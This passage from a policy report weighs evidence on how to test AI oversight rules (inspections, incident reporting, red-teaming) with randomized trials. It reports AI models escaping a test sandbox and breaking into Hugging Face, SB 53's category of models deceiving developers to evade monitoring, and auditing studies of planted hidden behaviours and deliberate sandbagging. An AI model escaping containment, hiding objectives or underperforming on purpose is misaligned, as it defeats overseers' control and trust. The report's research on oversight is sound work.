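| Price at the average facility | Up 24% |
| Price for the average patient | Up 4%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Health | Not measured |

The two price results differ because the increases were concentrated in clinics with few patients. Improvements at existing facilities accounted for 87% of the rise in the safety score. Printing a page of instructions could earn as many points as buying a waste system, yet the largest gains were in buildings, equipment and medium-cost supplies, so facilities did more than collect the easiest points. Posting each facility's grade in some of the markets made no additional difference.

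Bedoya and colleagues had no usable data on infections or deaths, partly because Kenya does not register about 45% of deaths. They assume that higher scores lead to better health. Research on many of the checklist's items supports that assumption, but the trial did not test it.

Scores in the comparison markets did not change between 2015 and 2018, even though the government published the standard in its official gazette in March 2016. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that publishing a standard achieves little without inspections.

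Enforcement was slow even in the inspected markets. Only 6% of facilities completed the full cycle of three inspections, and closures took an average of 70 days instead of the planned one day. Some clinics reopened without a licence. Faster enforcement might have had a larger effect. But the 12 inspectors were the best performers in a training course, and a national inspectorate might not find enough people of that standard.

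### Inspectors who disagree

The health department for Seattle and King County has measured how much its food inspectors differ. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a trial in which a lottery assigned half of them to peer review. For 16 weeks, these inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants in pairs, scoring each restaurant separately and then comparing results. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the paired inspectors cited major violations differently in 60% of inspections, even when they agreed on the risks. The department used these disagreements to write guidance and plan weekly training.

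The trial then compared over 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups did alone. Peer review increased the number of violations found by 17% to 19%. Ho explains that most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anyone, so the group also became more consistent. Substantial differences between inspectors remained. The trial did not measure food poisoning, and greater agreement doesn't prove that the extra citations were correct.

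Such disagreement weakens a trial in which inspectors measure the outcome. Let d be the probability that an inspector reports a fault that exists, and f the probability of reporting one that does not. Then

observed difference between arms = (d − f) × true difference

Suppose 40% of uninspected sites and 30% of inspected ones have a dangerous fault, and the people who measure the outcome find half the faults and never raise a false alarm. They will report faults at 20% and 15% of sites, so the apparent effect is 5 percentage points instead of 10. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 2.6 times as many sites as detecting the true one would.

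Using different inspectors in each arm can create an apparent effect where none exists. In nuclear safety, Ho reports, some inspectors detect fewer than 10% of violations and others more than 60%. If 40% of sites in each arm have a fault, an inspector who finds 10% of faults will report a rate of 4%, and one who finds 60% will report 24%. Every inspector should therefore measure sites in both arms, without knowing which arm a site is in. Training should also reach both arms at the same time, because the King County result shows that it can raise the number of reported faults even when the sites are no worse.

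Inconsistency also weakens the treatment, since an inspector who misses a fault can't order its repair. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) reviewed ways of making officials more consistent and found few rigorous studies, but the evidence favoured continuous methods such as peer review and monitoring over audits and appeals after the fact.

### What would carry over to an AI inspectorate

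An AI inspectorate could make repeat visits, as the Kenyan inspectors did, and return sooner to companies that did badly. It could also look for faults that two inspectors would probably agree on, such as a late incident report or a released model that differs from the one the company tested. Asking whether a safeguard is "adequate" would probably produce disagreements like those in King County.

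Penalties also exist, but New York's maximum fine is small for a company with billions in revenue. Inspections in Gujarat and Kenya could lead to a site's closure, so the results there may overstate what AI inspections would achieve.

The number of sites is a much bigger obstacle. The OSHA analysis had 16,141 observations and could only just detect an effect of 3.5%. A similar trial with a hundredth as many observations, about 160, would have a standard error ten times as large, so inspections would have to cut injuries by about 38% for it to have 80% power. Hospitals, employers and public agencies that use AI could supply enough sites for such a trial, but there are too few frontier developers.

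AI also changes faster than a factory or a clinic. A guard on a machine can prevent injuries for years, so OSHA's researchers could reasonably count injuries over five years. At the current pace of major releases, a developer would replace its model three times during a trial as long as the one in Kenya. The next version might undo a repair, or remove the same fault at uninspected companies. Trials of AI inspections will need shorter follow-up periods, and should record whether a company's testing and security practices last from one model to the next.

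AI regulators also lack an agreed measure of harm. American employers must log injuries under one federal rule, and insurance claims provide a second count. Companies that use AI have no common log of the harm it causes, so an inspectorate would have to define serious failures and start counting them at every site before the first lottery. Meanwhile, it could send pairs of inspectors to the same products, as King County did, and rewrite the checklist items they disagree on.

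## Incident reporting

Rules that require companies to report AI incidents are meant to give inspectors a shared record of harm, which they currently lack. The record is hard to interpret because reports can rise either when AI becomes more dangerous or when companies become more open. A trial of a reporting rule therefore has to measure incidents separately from reports.

### From an event to its prevention

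Incident reporting prevents harm only if six steps succeed. Somebody has to detect the event, recognise it as reportable and file a report. Then an analyst has to find the cause, someone has to warn others who could suffer the same failure, and the developer has to repair the system.

Driverless cars have gone through most of this sequence. In May 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Avride's driving software after identifying 16 crashes. By August Avride had filed a recall to update the software in 223 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. A recall doesn't guarantee the repair works. Waymo's robotaxis reportedly kept passing stopped school buses illegally after a software fix, and NHTSA is now investigating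 whether the fix worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Both companies disclosed the break-in, but it did not meet the legal definition of a reportable incident in California, Illinois or New York, according to AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI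 has since asked California to strengthen its law.

A trial could try to improve any of the six steps:

| Step | What the lottery could vary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether software alerts staff to unusual actions by a model | Share of planted test events that staff notice |
| Recognition | Whether staff get the legal definition alone or with worked examples | Share of test cases they classify correctly |
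| Report | Who learns the reporter's name | Share of recognised events that they report |
| Analysis | Whether the form asks about causes | Share of reports from which an analyst can identify the cause |
| Warning | Which users of a faulty system get a warning first | Repeats of the failure before the repair |
| Repair | Whether the regulator retests the system | Repeats of the failure after the repair |

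### What companies must report now

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The text of the law, which the law firm Sidley has republished, covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
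- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the fourth requires no actual harm, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it.

The EU AI Act creates two separate duties to report serious incidents. *Article 73* covers providers of high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 73 starts on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so there may be few reports to study until those begin. The deadlines below for general-purpose models come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

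Since 2021, NHTSA has required reports of crashes involving cars with automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which a person must supervise. The stated purpose of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* is to give the agency timely notice of crashes so that it can respond to safety concerns.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report |
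|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One of the four critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share it within government |
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authorities |
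| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office |
| US crash reports | A crash above a set level of harm, with the system in use shortly before | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for minor crashes of automated driving systems | NHTSA, which publishes the records with some details withheld |

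Only the American crash records are published individually. California exempts its incident reports from the public-records law and will publish anonymised yearly summaries instead. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so there is no official count yet for the reporting law's first year.

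California's report form may also limit what anyone can learn from an incident. According to Counsel Stack, a legal database, the law specifies four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to include the cause or the repair. The European rule for high-risk systems goes further and requires the provider to investigate the incident and take corrective action. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer's team at the Carnegie Endowment, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California has to make early.

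### Why reports can double when incidents fall

The number of reports is the product of two quantities:

reports = incidents × reporting rate

Suppose a new duty cuts the actual number of incidents from 100 to 80 a year and raises the share that companies report from 20% to 50%. Reports would double from 20 to 40 even though safety had improved.

Even in a randomized trial, report counts alone can't show whether oversight changed the number of incidents or the share of them that gets reported. The ratio of reports between the two arms is the ratio of incidents times the ratio of reporting rates. If the treatment arm has 0.8 times as many incidents as the control arm and 2.5 times the reporting rate, it will have twice as many reports. It would also have twice as many reports if incidents doubled and the reporting rate stayed the same. To distinguish these cases, researchers must measure incidents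 or the reporting rate without relying on the report counts.

The reporting rate is the product of the rates at the first three steps. If staff detect 80% of incidents, recognise half of those as reportable and report half of the ones they recognise, the reporting rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%. A confidentiality promise that persuaded staff to report every incident they recognised would raise the rate to only 40%. Reaching 50% would also require better detection or a clearer definition of a reportable incident.

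A company's rate of reported crashes can depend heavily on its equipment. NHTSA warns that companies differ widely in their ability to record crashes and transmit the data, so a company with better sensors may report more crashes than an equally dangerous competitor. Rule changes can also affect the count. In 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems if they were reportable only because the car had to be towed away, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. A drop in reports after that change is therefore not evidence that crashes declined.

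California may soon create a break in the other direction. In November, the Governor announced a recommendation to expand incident reporting, after what the announcement called dozens of recent cases of models escaping test environments and attacking outside platforms. If the state widens the definition, it should mark which new reports would also have met the old one, so that researchers can compare counts from before and after the change.

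### Four ways to measure what companies don't report

**An independent count.** Suppose outside researchers find 30 incidents through news stories and affected customers, and companies had reported 6 of them. The estimated reporting rate is 6/30 = 20%. If companies reported 20 incidents in total, the estimated number of incidents is

20 × 30 / 6 = 100

This works only if incidents on the outside list are no more likely to be reported than others. They probably are more likely, because a company gains little by hiding an incident that is already in the newspapers. The estimate would then overstate the reporting rate and understate the number of incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that could serve as the outside list. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records the Hugging Face break-in as an incident, even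 though California's law did not require a report. But the monitor can't list an escape that a company noticed and kept secret.

Researchers can measure the reporting rate directly by planting harmless events that staff ought to report and counting how many they report. A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If staff report 10 of 50 planted events, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 11% to 33%. If they also report 20 real incidents, that interval is consistent with a true total of about 60 to 180. The planted events must also resemble real ones closely enough that staff don't treat them as drills.

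Graders can read a random sample of a product's logs in both arms, as in the audit trial proposed earlier. This works well for frequent, minor failures. If an incident occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none, so software would first have to flag suspicious conversations so that graders could sample those more heavily.

Researchers can conduct a confidential follow-up survey asking employees what happened, and compare their answers with the official reports. Employees may conceal incidents in the survey too if they think a manager could trace their answers.

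### Protecting people who report harassment

A trial in Bangladesh measured how much that fear matters. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) worked with a large garment manufacturer to survey workers by phone about harassment by managers. The sample was 2,245 workers, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*.

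For some workers, chosen at random, the researchers used "hard garbling". The survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the workers had said. A manager who saw a complaint beside a worker's name couldn't tell whether the worker had made it. Researchers can still recover the overall rate because they know how often the survey inserts a complaint. If it does so with probability π, then

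true share = (recorded share − π) / (1 − π)

With π = 20% and a recorded share of 24.8%, the true share is 4.8/80 = 6%.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Implied share with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

Workers were randomly assigned to the garbled survey, so the two groups should have suffered about the same amount of harassment, and the increases therefore reflect a change in reporting. If no worker made a false report, direct questions had captured at most about a quarter of physical harassment and 70% of threats. Direct questions also made threats look almost seven times as common as physical harassment, when the ratio with garbling was only about 2.5. AI incident counts could mislead in the same way if companies hide their worst failures most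 often.

Boudreau and colleagues also tested two gentler measures, building rapport with workers and removing information about which team they belonged to. Neither had a significant overall effect on reporting, and removing the team information left the researchers unable to calculate team-level results. This kind of anonymity could do an AI regulator more harm than good, because the regulator needs to know which system failed.

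Garbling would suit a survey of AI developers' staff better than an official reporting channel. An engineer could safely answer yes when asked whether a model had recently escaped its test environment. But a regulator couldn't open an investigation based on one recorded yes, because the computer might have inserted it. Garbling also adds noise. In the example above, a garbled survey needs about five times as many respondents to estimate a 6% share as precisely as a survey with truthful direct answers, so it would reveal little about a safety team of twenty.

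### Breach notices and identity theft

The trial in Bangladesh measured reporting but not whether reports reduced harassment. Research on data breaches has tried to measure the final outcome. At different times, American states adopted laws requiring companies to notify people whose personal data has been lost or stolen. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used this staggered adoption in a difference-in-differences study of identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

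Romanosky and colleagues estimate that corporate breaches cause no more than 35% of known identity thefts. A 6.1% reduction in those thefts would lower total identity theft by only about 2% (0.061 × 0.35 = 0.021), which is hard to detect. An earlier draft of their paper, presented in 2008 with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

Their outcome also has the reporting-rate problem because it counts complaints. A letter warning people that criminals may have their data could make them more likely to notice fraud and complain about it. A rise of about 2% in complaints per theft would hide a 2% fall in thefts, so the laws may have worked better than the estimate suggests. Companies that operate nationally could also have improved security in states without a law, which would bias the estimate in the same direction.

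Later work has not settled the matter. Kesari applied a version of synthetic control designed for staggered adoption to complaint data going back to 2000. The abstract in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* stresses that the laws differ in who can enforce them, whether companies must also notify regulators, and how much risk of harm triggers a notice. Treating them as one intervention can hide which versions work. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the laws' effectiveness as far from settled.

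Breach notices can work by letting people protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, or by making companies improve security to avoid embarrassment and lost sales. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so they can't work in either way. Their benefits have to come mostly from what officials learn from them and do in response, which the breach studies did not test.

### Publicity as a deterrent

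The strongest evidence on publicity comes from workplace safety, though it concerns violations that inspectors found, not incidents that companies reported. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared what happened around employers with fines just above and just below the cutoff. The two groups had committed similar violations, but OSHA was much more likely to issue a press release about those above it.

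After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. These workplaces also had fewer injuries, so lenient inspectors are an unlikely explanation for the fall in violations. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

Employers seem to have acted because they feared their workers' reaction. That pressure may be weaker today. In a summary of the study, the American Economic Association notes that unions have declined and local newspapers are struggling, although social media might partly replace them. AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a damaging press release could worry them too, but no study has tested this.

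A regulator who wants to copy OSHA should publicise what inspectors or auditors discover rather than companies' own reports, because publicising those would punish companies for being open. Suppose a state starts naming every developer that reports an incident. Developers take more care, so incidents fall from 100 to 90, but the share they report falls from 50% to 20%. The state now receives 18 reports instead of 50, and the 32 lost reports could have helped it prevent other incidents. If it relied on reports to measure progress, it would also think incidents had fallen by 64% when they had fallen by 10%.

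### A trial of confidentiality and feedback

Organisations that use AI have enough sites for a trial. Suppose a state requires 200 benefit offices to report serious errors by an AI tool that summarises claims. Two separate lotteries each select half the offices, putting 50 in each of the four combinations.

The first lottery varies confidentiality. In the selected offices, reports go to an outside body, which removes the names of the office and the employee before passing the reports on. It keeps a record of the names so an analyst can still call back with questions. In the other offices, the department sees the names. The second lottery varies feedback. In the selected offices, everyone who files a report learns within 30 days what the analyst found and what the vendor changed. The legal duty, the definition and the deadline are the same in all offices.

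The primary outcome is the share of planted errors that staff report. From the fourth month, once some employees have received feedback, the trial office sends each office ten fictitious claims over six months. In each claim, the AI summary omits a document that would change the decision. The trial office cancels the claims before any money is paid.

To detect a rise in reporting from 20% to 30% with 80% power at the 0.005 threshold, each arm needs about

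(2.81 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 493

independent test events. With ten events per office and an intracluster correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Each arm then needs 937 events, or 94 offices, so 100 offices per arm are enough to test each change on its own. They are not enough to show whether confidentiality and feedback work better together.

Blinded graders also read a random sample of real claims from every office to estimate how many errors the tool makes. Comparing this estimate with the number of real errors reported gives a second measure of the reporting rate and shows whether staff report real errors as often as planted ones.

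Testing the report form would be even cheaper. Each time an employee opens the reporting page, software could randomly show either a short form modelled on California's four items or a longer one that also asks about causes. The outcome should be the share of all opened forms that give an analyst enough information to identify the cause. Counting only completed forms would make the longer form look better than it is if many people abandoned it.

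None of this would show whether more reports lead to less harm. When the vendor repairs the tool, it improves in all 200 offices, including those that reported nothing, so the arms would have similar error rates even if the reports were very useful. A separate trial could test whether warnings help offices avoid known errors. When the department discovers a fault that the vendor can't repair at once, it could brief offices in random order over several days and count how often each office repeats the error before and after its briefing.

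The results would also carry over poorly to the most important decision under SB 53, which is whether a frontier developer reports an incident to the state. A developer that reports losing control of its own model may be giving evidence against itself, whereas a benefits clerk risks little by reporting a vendor's mistake. Managers and lawyers will probably make the developer's decision together. Researchers could randomize confidentiality terms among a developer's teams, but they would learn only whether engineers tell the company about an incident, not whether the company tells the state.

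## Required red-teaming and security testing

Unlike incident reporting, which happens after something has gone wrong, a red-team mandate is meant to prevent incidents. The case for a mandate depends on both red-teaming finding flaws and the requirement making released systems safer, but most of the evidence bears only on the first claim.

### From a found flaw to a safer release

After a tester finds a flaw, someone must judge whether it is serious (triage), engineers must repair it, and a manager must decide whether to delay the release until it is repaired.

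flaws removed = flaws present × share found × share judged serious × share repaired before release

Suppose a product has 100 dangerous flaws. Testers find 60% of them, managers accept 70% of those as serious, and engineers repair half of the accepted ones before launch. That removes 21 flaws. A better team that found 90% would raise the number to about 31. Keeping the original team but delaying the launch until engineers had repaired every accepted flaw would raise it to 42.

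Official requirements have mostly concerned finding flaws rather than fixing them. Seven leading AI companies promised in 2023 to red-team their models, but the commitments did not define the term, as Ho and colleagues point out in *The Law of Evaluation*. A 2024 White House memo, since rescinded, told federal agencies to write red-teaming into their contracts with AI vendors and to obtain the results, but an agency can receive complete results for a product whose flaws nobody has fixed.

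### Planting flaws to measure detection

Organisers can estimate what share of a system's flaws a team finds by planting known flaws, called seeded faults. They cannot calculate this share from the real flaws alone because nobody knows how many a system contains. If a team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate is 60%. If it also finds 30 real ones, the estimated number of real flaws is 30 / 0.6 = 50, which leaves 20 unfound. The estimate is right only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones.

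In a blind auditing exercise, organisers train a hidden behaviour into an AI model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Three of four teams succeeded in an early exercise run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent and tests that agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, in which a team had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming in tests.

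| Exercise | Who searched | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Weights and training data for three teams, prompts only for the fourth | Three teams found the hidden objective |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One team of 3–4 people, 160 person-hours | Prompts and model internals | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team, 80 more person-hours | Also allowed to train the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
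| *AuditBench*, basic | AI agent, 16 attempts per model | Chat only | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | The same agent | Chat plus a second AI that writes varied test inputs | 58.0% of attempts |

The team that failed in the first exercise was the one with the least access. That is weak evidence that access mattered, because even if it made no difference, the only failure had a one in four chance of falling on that team. In the larger comparison in *AuditBench*, tools for examining a model's internals helped the agent with the easier models but not with the harder ones, and the best results came from tools that didn't need access to the internals. Some tools that produced good clues on their own did not help, because the agent seldom used them or couldn't tell the clues from noise. A mandate that gives testers deeper access may therefore achieve little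 if they lack the skill to use it.

Detection also depended on how the organisers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. A detection rate measured with one kind of planted flaw could therefore be badly wrong for flaws that arise by accident. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, so an agent running on a newer model may do better.

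Success rates are hard to interpret without a count of false alarms. Every *AuditBench* model had a hidden behaviour, and the agent could make ten guesses at it. Taylor and colleagues included three sound models, some with odd but harmless habits, and in the first phase the team wrongly flagged all three. Its final score was 2 out of 5, which it could have matched by flagging every model. Because the organisers built the models to fool the team, the exercise is a better guide to auditing dishonest developers than careless ones. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a general detection rate because they tested only one team on a few models.

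*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), one of the newest papers to use a blind auditor, lets an AI auditor answer that a model has no hidden behaviour. But its instructions also require it to commit to the most likely behaviour even when the evidence is weak, which could encourage false alarms.

False alarms make triage harder. Suppose 10 of 100 releases have a hidden flaw, and a team catches 60% of these but also flags 30% of the sound releases. The team raises 6 correct alarms and 27 false ones. Managers who see more than four false alarms for every real one may start releasing products without waiting for an investigation.

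### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Two teams that search the same product independently can estimate the number of remaining flaws without planting any. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. It uses the same arithmetic as comparing company reports with an outside list of incidents.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all flaws, then its own 40 imply a total of

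40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 remain. This estimate is rough because the teams found only 12 of the same flaws. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65 to 130 for the total number of flaws.

The calculation assumes that the second team is as likely to find a flaw the first team found as one it missed. Teams with the same training and tools violate this assumption because they find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Suppose a product has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team finds 35 flaws, and on average 18.5 are on both lists. The estimated total is 35 × 35 / 18.5 ≈ 66, but the true total is 100. The developer would think that about 15 flaws remained undiscovered, when there were 48 or 49.

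Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error. If one team tests for privacy failures and the other for dangerous advice, they will share few findings, and the estimate will be too high. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, which is fairly easy for a bug in a line of code but harder for a chatbot that gives bad advice in many wordings.

### Testers and experts who disagree

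The ARIA pilot, in which the American standards agency tested seven AI applications, shows how much the count can depend on who judges. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted the applications for three tasks: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. Red-teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, field testers used them for everyday purposes, and engineers ran scripted prompts. Seven annotators assessed conversations from all three kinds of test.

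Annotators who read the scripted tests of one meal planner rated its risk at 6.30 out of 10, but its field testers rated it at 2.03. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three possible reasons: users missed problems that the annotators noticed, the model handled isolated scripted prompts badly, or the scripts did not resemble real use.

The scores that NIST (2025) published with the pilot help to separate these explanations, because annotators also assessed the field testers' conversations, giving them a 3.56. Of the 4.27-point gap, 2.74 points therefore come from the difference between the two sets of conversations and 1.53 from the difference between the two groups of judges, so the choice of conversations accounts for almost two-thirds of the apparent disagreement. Even the remaining 1.53 points are not purely a difference of opinion, since the annotators and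 testers answered different questions. Field testers were not always more lenient than annotators. They gave the television application a 5.00, while annotators gave the same kind of conversations a 3.58.

The annotators' own judgements also changed after calibration. Among cases where they gave a definite answer, they found a broken rule in 29% of the uncalibrated data (185 of 630) and 18% of the calibrated data (49 of 267). The two sets may not cover the same conversations, but a difference of that size could easily hide the effect of a mandate or be mistaken for one. A rule that requires a product to score below some level of risk should therefore specify who judges it and which conversations they read, so that a developer can't choose whichever test gives the lowest score.

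### Telling an owner about a flaw

Computer-security researchers have directly studied the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. They scan the internet for faulty systems, notify some of the owners and leave others as a comparison group, then check which systems get repaired.

In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues studied whether reporting flaws to website owners gets them fixed, using more than 44,000 vulnerable sites. They sent 35,832 reports, but only 2,064 (5.8%) were viewed. About 40% of the sites whose reports were viewed fixed the flaw, or 2.3% of the reports sent. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still exploitable, so far more sites had become safe than the reports could directly explain. The notified sites did only marginally better than the comparison group.

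*Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial with 2,320 operators whose networks let attackers disguise where their traffic came from. The researchers tried eight combinations of message and channel, and none produced significantly more repairs than sending nothing. An earlier study without a control group had concluded that notifications raised the repair rate by about 50%. In the 2022 trial, operators in every group made repairs, including those who received no message, so the earlier study may have counted repairs that would have happened anyway. Similarly, a developer that lists the flaws it fixed after a red-team exercise could be including flaws it would have fixed without the exercise.

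Other campaigns have worked better. In *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026) notified the owners of 581 hacked German websites. Over eight weeks, notified sites took an average of 40 to 42 days to repair, depending on the sender, compared with 52 days for 205 sites whose owners were not notified. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers randomized the wording of the messages but not who received one. For example, they never put schools or hospitals in the comparison group. Even after two notices, 58% of the notified sites remained hacked, and many owners later said they had overlooked the messages or taken them for spam.

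In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, a randomized trial with 4,754 websites that exposed visitors' data, Hennig and colleagues found that the share of owners who fixed the problem ranged from 33.9% to 76.3%, depending on the notice's sender, its wording and whether it came by letter or email. Letters worked better than emails, and mentioning fines increased repairs. Making repairs easier may also help. Mirian (2023), in *On the Theory and Practice of Vulnerability Remediation*, reports that the share of systems patched rose from 3% to 78% with notices designed to save administrators effort.

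Most owners who read the report did not fix the flaw, so a red-team mandate is likely to achieve more if it sets a deadline for repairs, requires a retest and penalises developers that ignore serious findings. The very low rates of contact do not apply to AI developers that commission a red team, because they will not mistake its report for spam.

### Phishing training and the problem with counting completions

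Employers often have to provide security training, and auditors can easily check whether staff have completed it. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested whether such training works at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails, which imitate real attempts to trick people into clicking a harmful link. The researchers randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, and in the fifth, they saw only an error message.

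Employees in the training groups clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails. The result was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. An email about a password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change to holiday policy fooled 30.8%. An employer could therefore report a large improvement without training anyone, by sending emails that are harder to spot first and easier ones later.

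Few employees paid attention to the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and they completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email than others who had been offered one. But they chose to finish, so they may already have been more careful.

The hospital also required an annual course, and in an average month 84% of employees were up to date with it. Those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long ago. The researchers did not randomize the timing of the course, so this is weaker evidence than the trial. Still, an inspector who looked only at completion records would have found the hospital largely compliant, even though 56% of staff clicked on at least one simulated attack in eight months.

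Red-teaming could work better than training because it gives engineers specific flaws to repair. But it is just as easy to complete without any benefit. A developer can hire a friendly team, give it two days, file the report and release the product unchanged. Regulators who judge a mandate by the number of exercises completed would count that as a success.

### A trial across product releases

A trial could test which features of a red-team exercise lead to safer releases. Suppose 100 vendors of AI customer-service agents each plan four major releases over two years, and all must red-team every release. Three separate lotteries determine how they do the red-teaming.

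| Element | Plan |
|---|---|
| Independence | The vendor's own staff, or an outside team that the trial office picks |
| Time | One week or four |
| Access | The finished product only, or also its code, settings and logs |
| Balance | Each vendor has two releases on each side of every lottery |
| Primary outcome | Serious flaws that a separate team finds in the three months after release |
| Secondary outcomes | Share of planted faults found; share of serious findings repaired before release; days of delay |

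A separate team looks for flaws in every release, because counting only the flaws that customers report would make unpopular products look safe when fewer people use them. The team spends the same number of hours on each release and does not know how the vendor tested it. Planted faults measure how well testing detects flaws, and the trial office removes them before launch.

Suppose a release tested in the weaker way has an average of 4 serious flaws, the smallest effect worth detecting is a reduction to 3, and the variance is twice the average. For 80% power at the 0.005 threshold, each side of a lottery needs

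(2.81 + 0.84)² × (8 + 6) / (4 − 3)² ≈ 187 releases

The 400 releases give 200 on each side of a comparison, which is enough to test each feature separately but not to show whether the features work better together.

The secondary outcomes would help explain a disappointing result. If outside teams found more planted faults but the releases they tested had just as many flaws after launch, the records would show whether managers had dismissed the findings or engineers had run out of time. If a vendor cancels a bad release because of what the testers found, the analyst should count it as having no flaws after launch, as with withdrawn products in the auditor trial.

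Vendors will apply lessons from one release to the next, which makes the two groups in each lottery more alike and hides part of the effect. The analyst can check for this by seeing whether the estimated effect shrinks between the first release and the fourth.

Since every release gets some red-teaming, this trial can't show whether requiring it is better than not requiring it. A regulator could test that by phasing in the requirement vendor by vendor, in random order, and having the separate team search all vendors' releases from the start. Either trial would miss flaws that the separate team also fails to find, including those in a model that behaves differently when tested.

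## Human review of AI decisions

Testers can miss flaws that later appear in an AI system's daily output, and the person required to check that output may be the last safeguard. Human review requirements are based on the assumption that reviewers correct wrong decisions more often than they overturn right ones. Few studies have tested that assumption directly, and the best-known trial tested something slightly different.

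### What to compare and what to count

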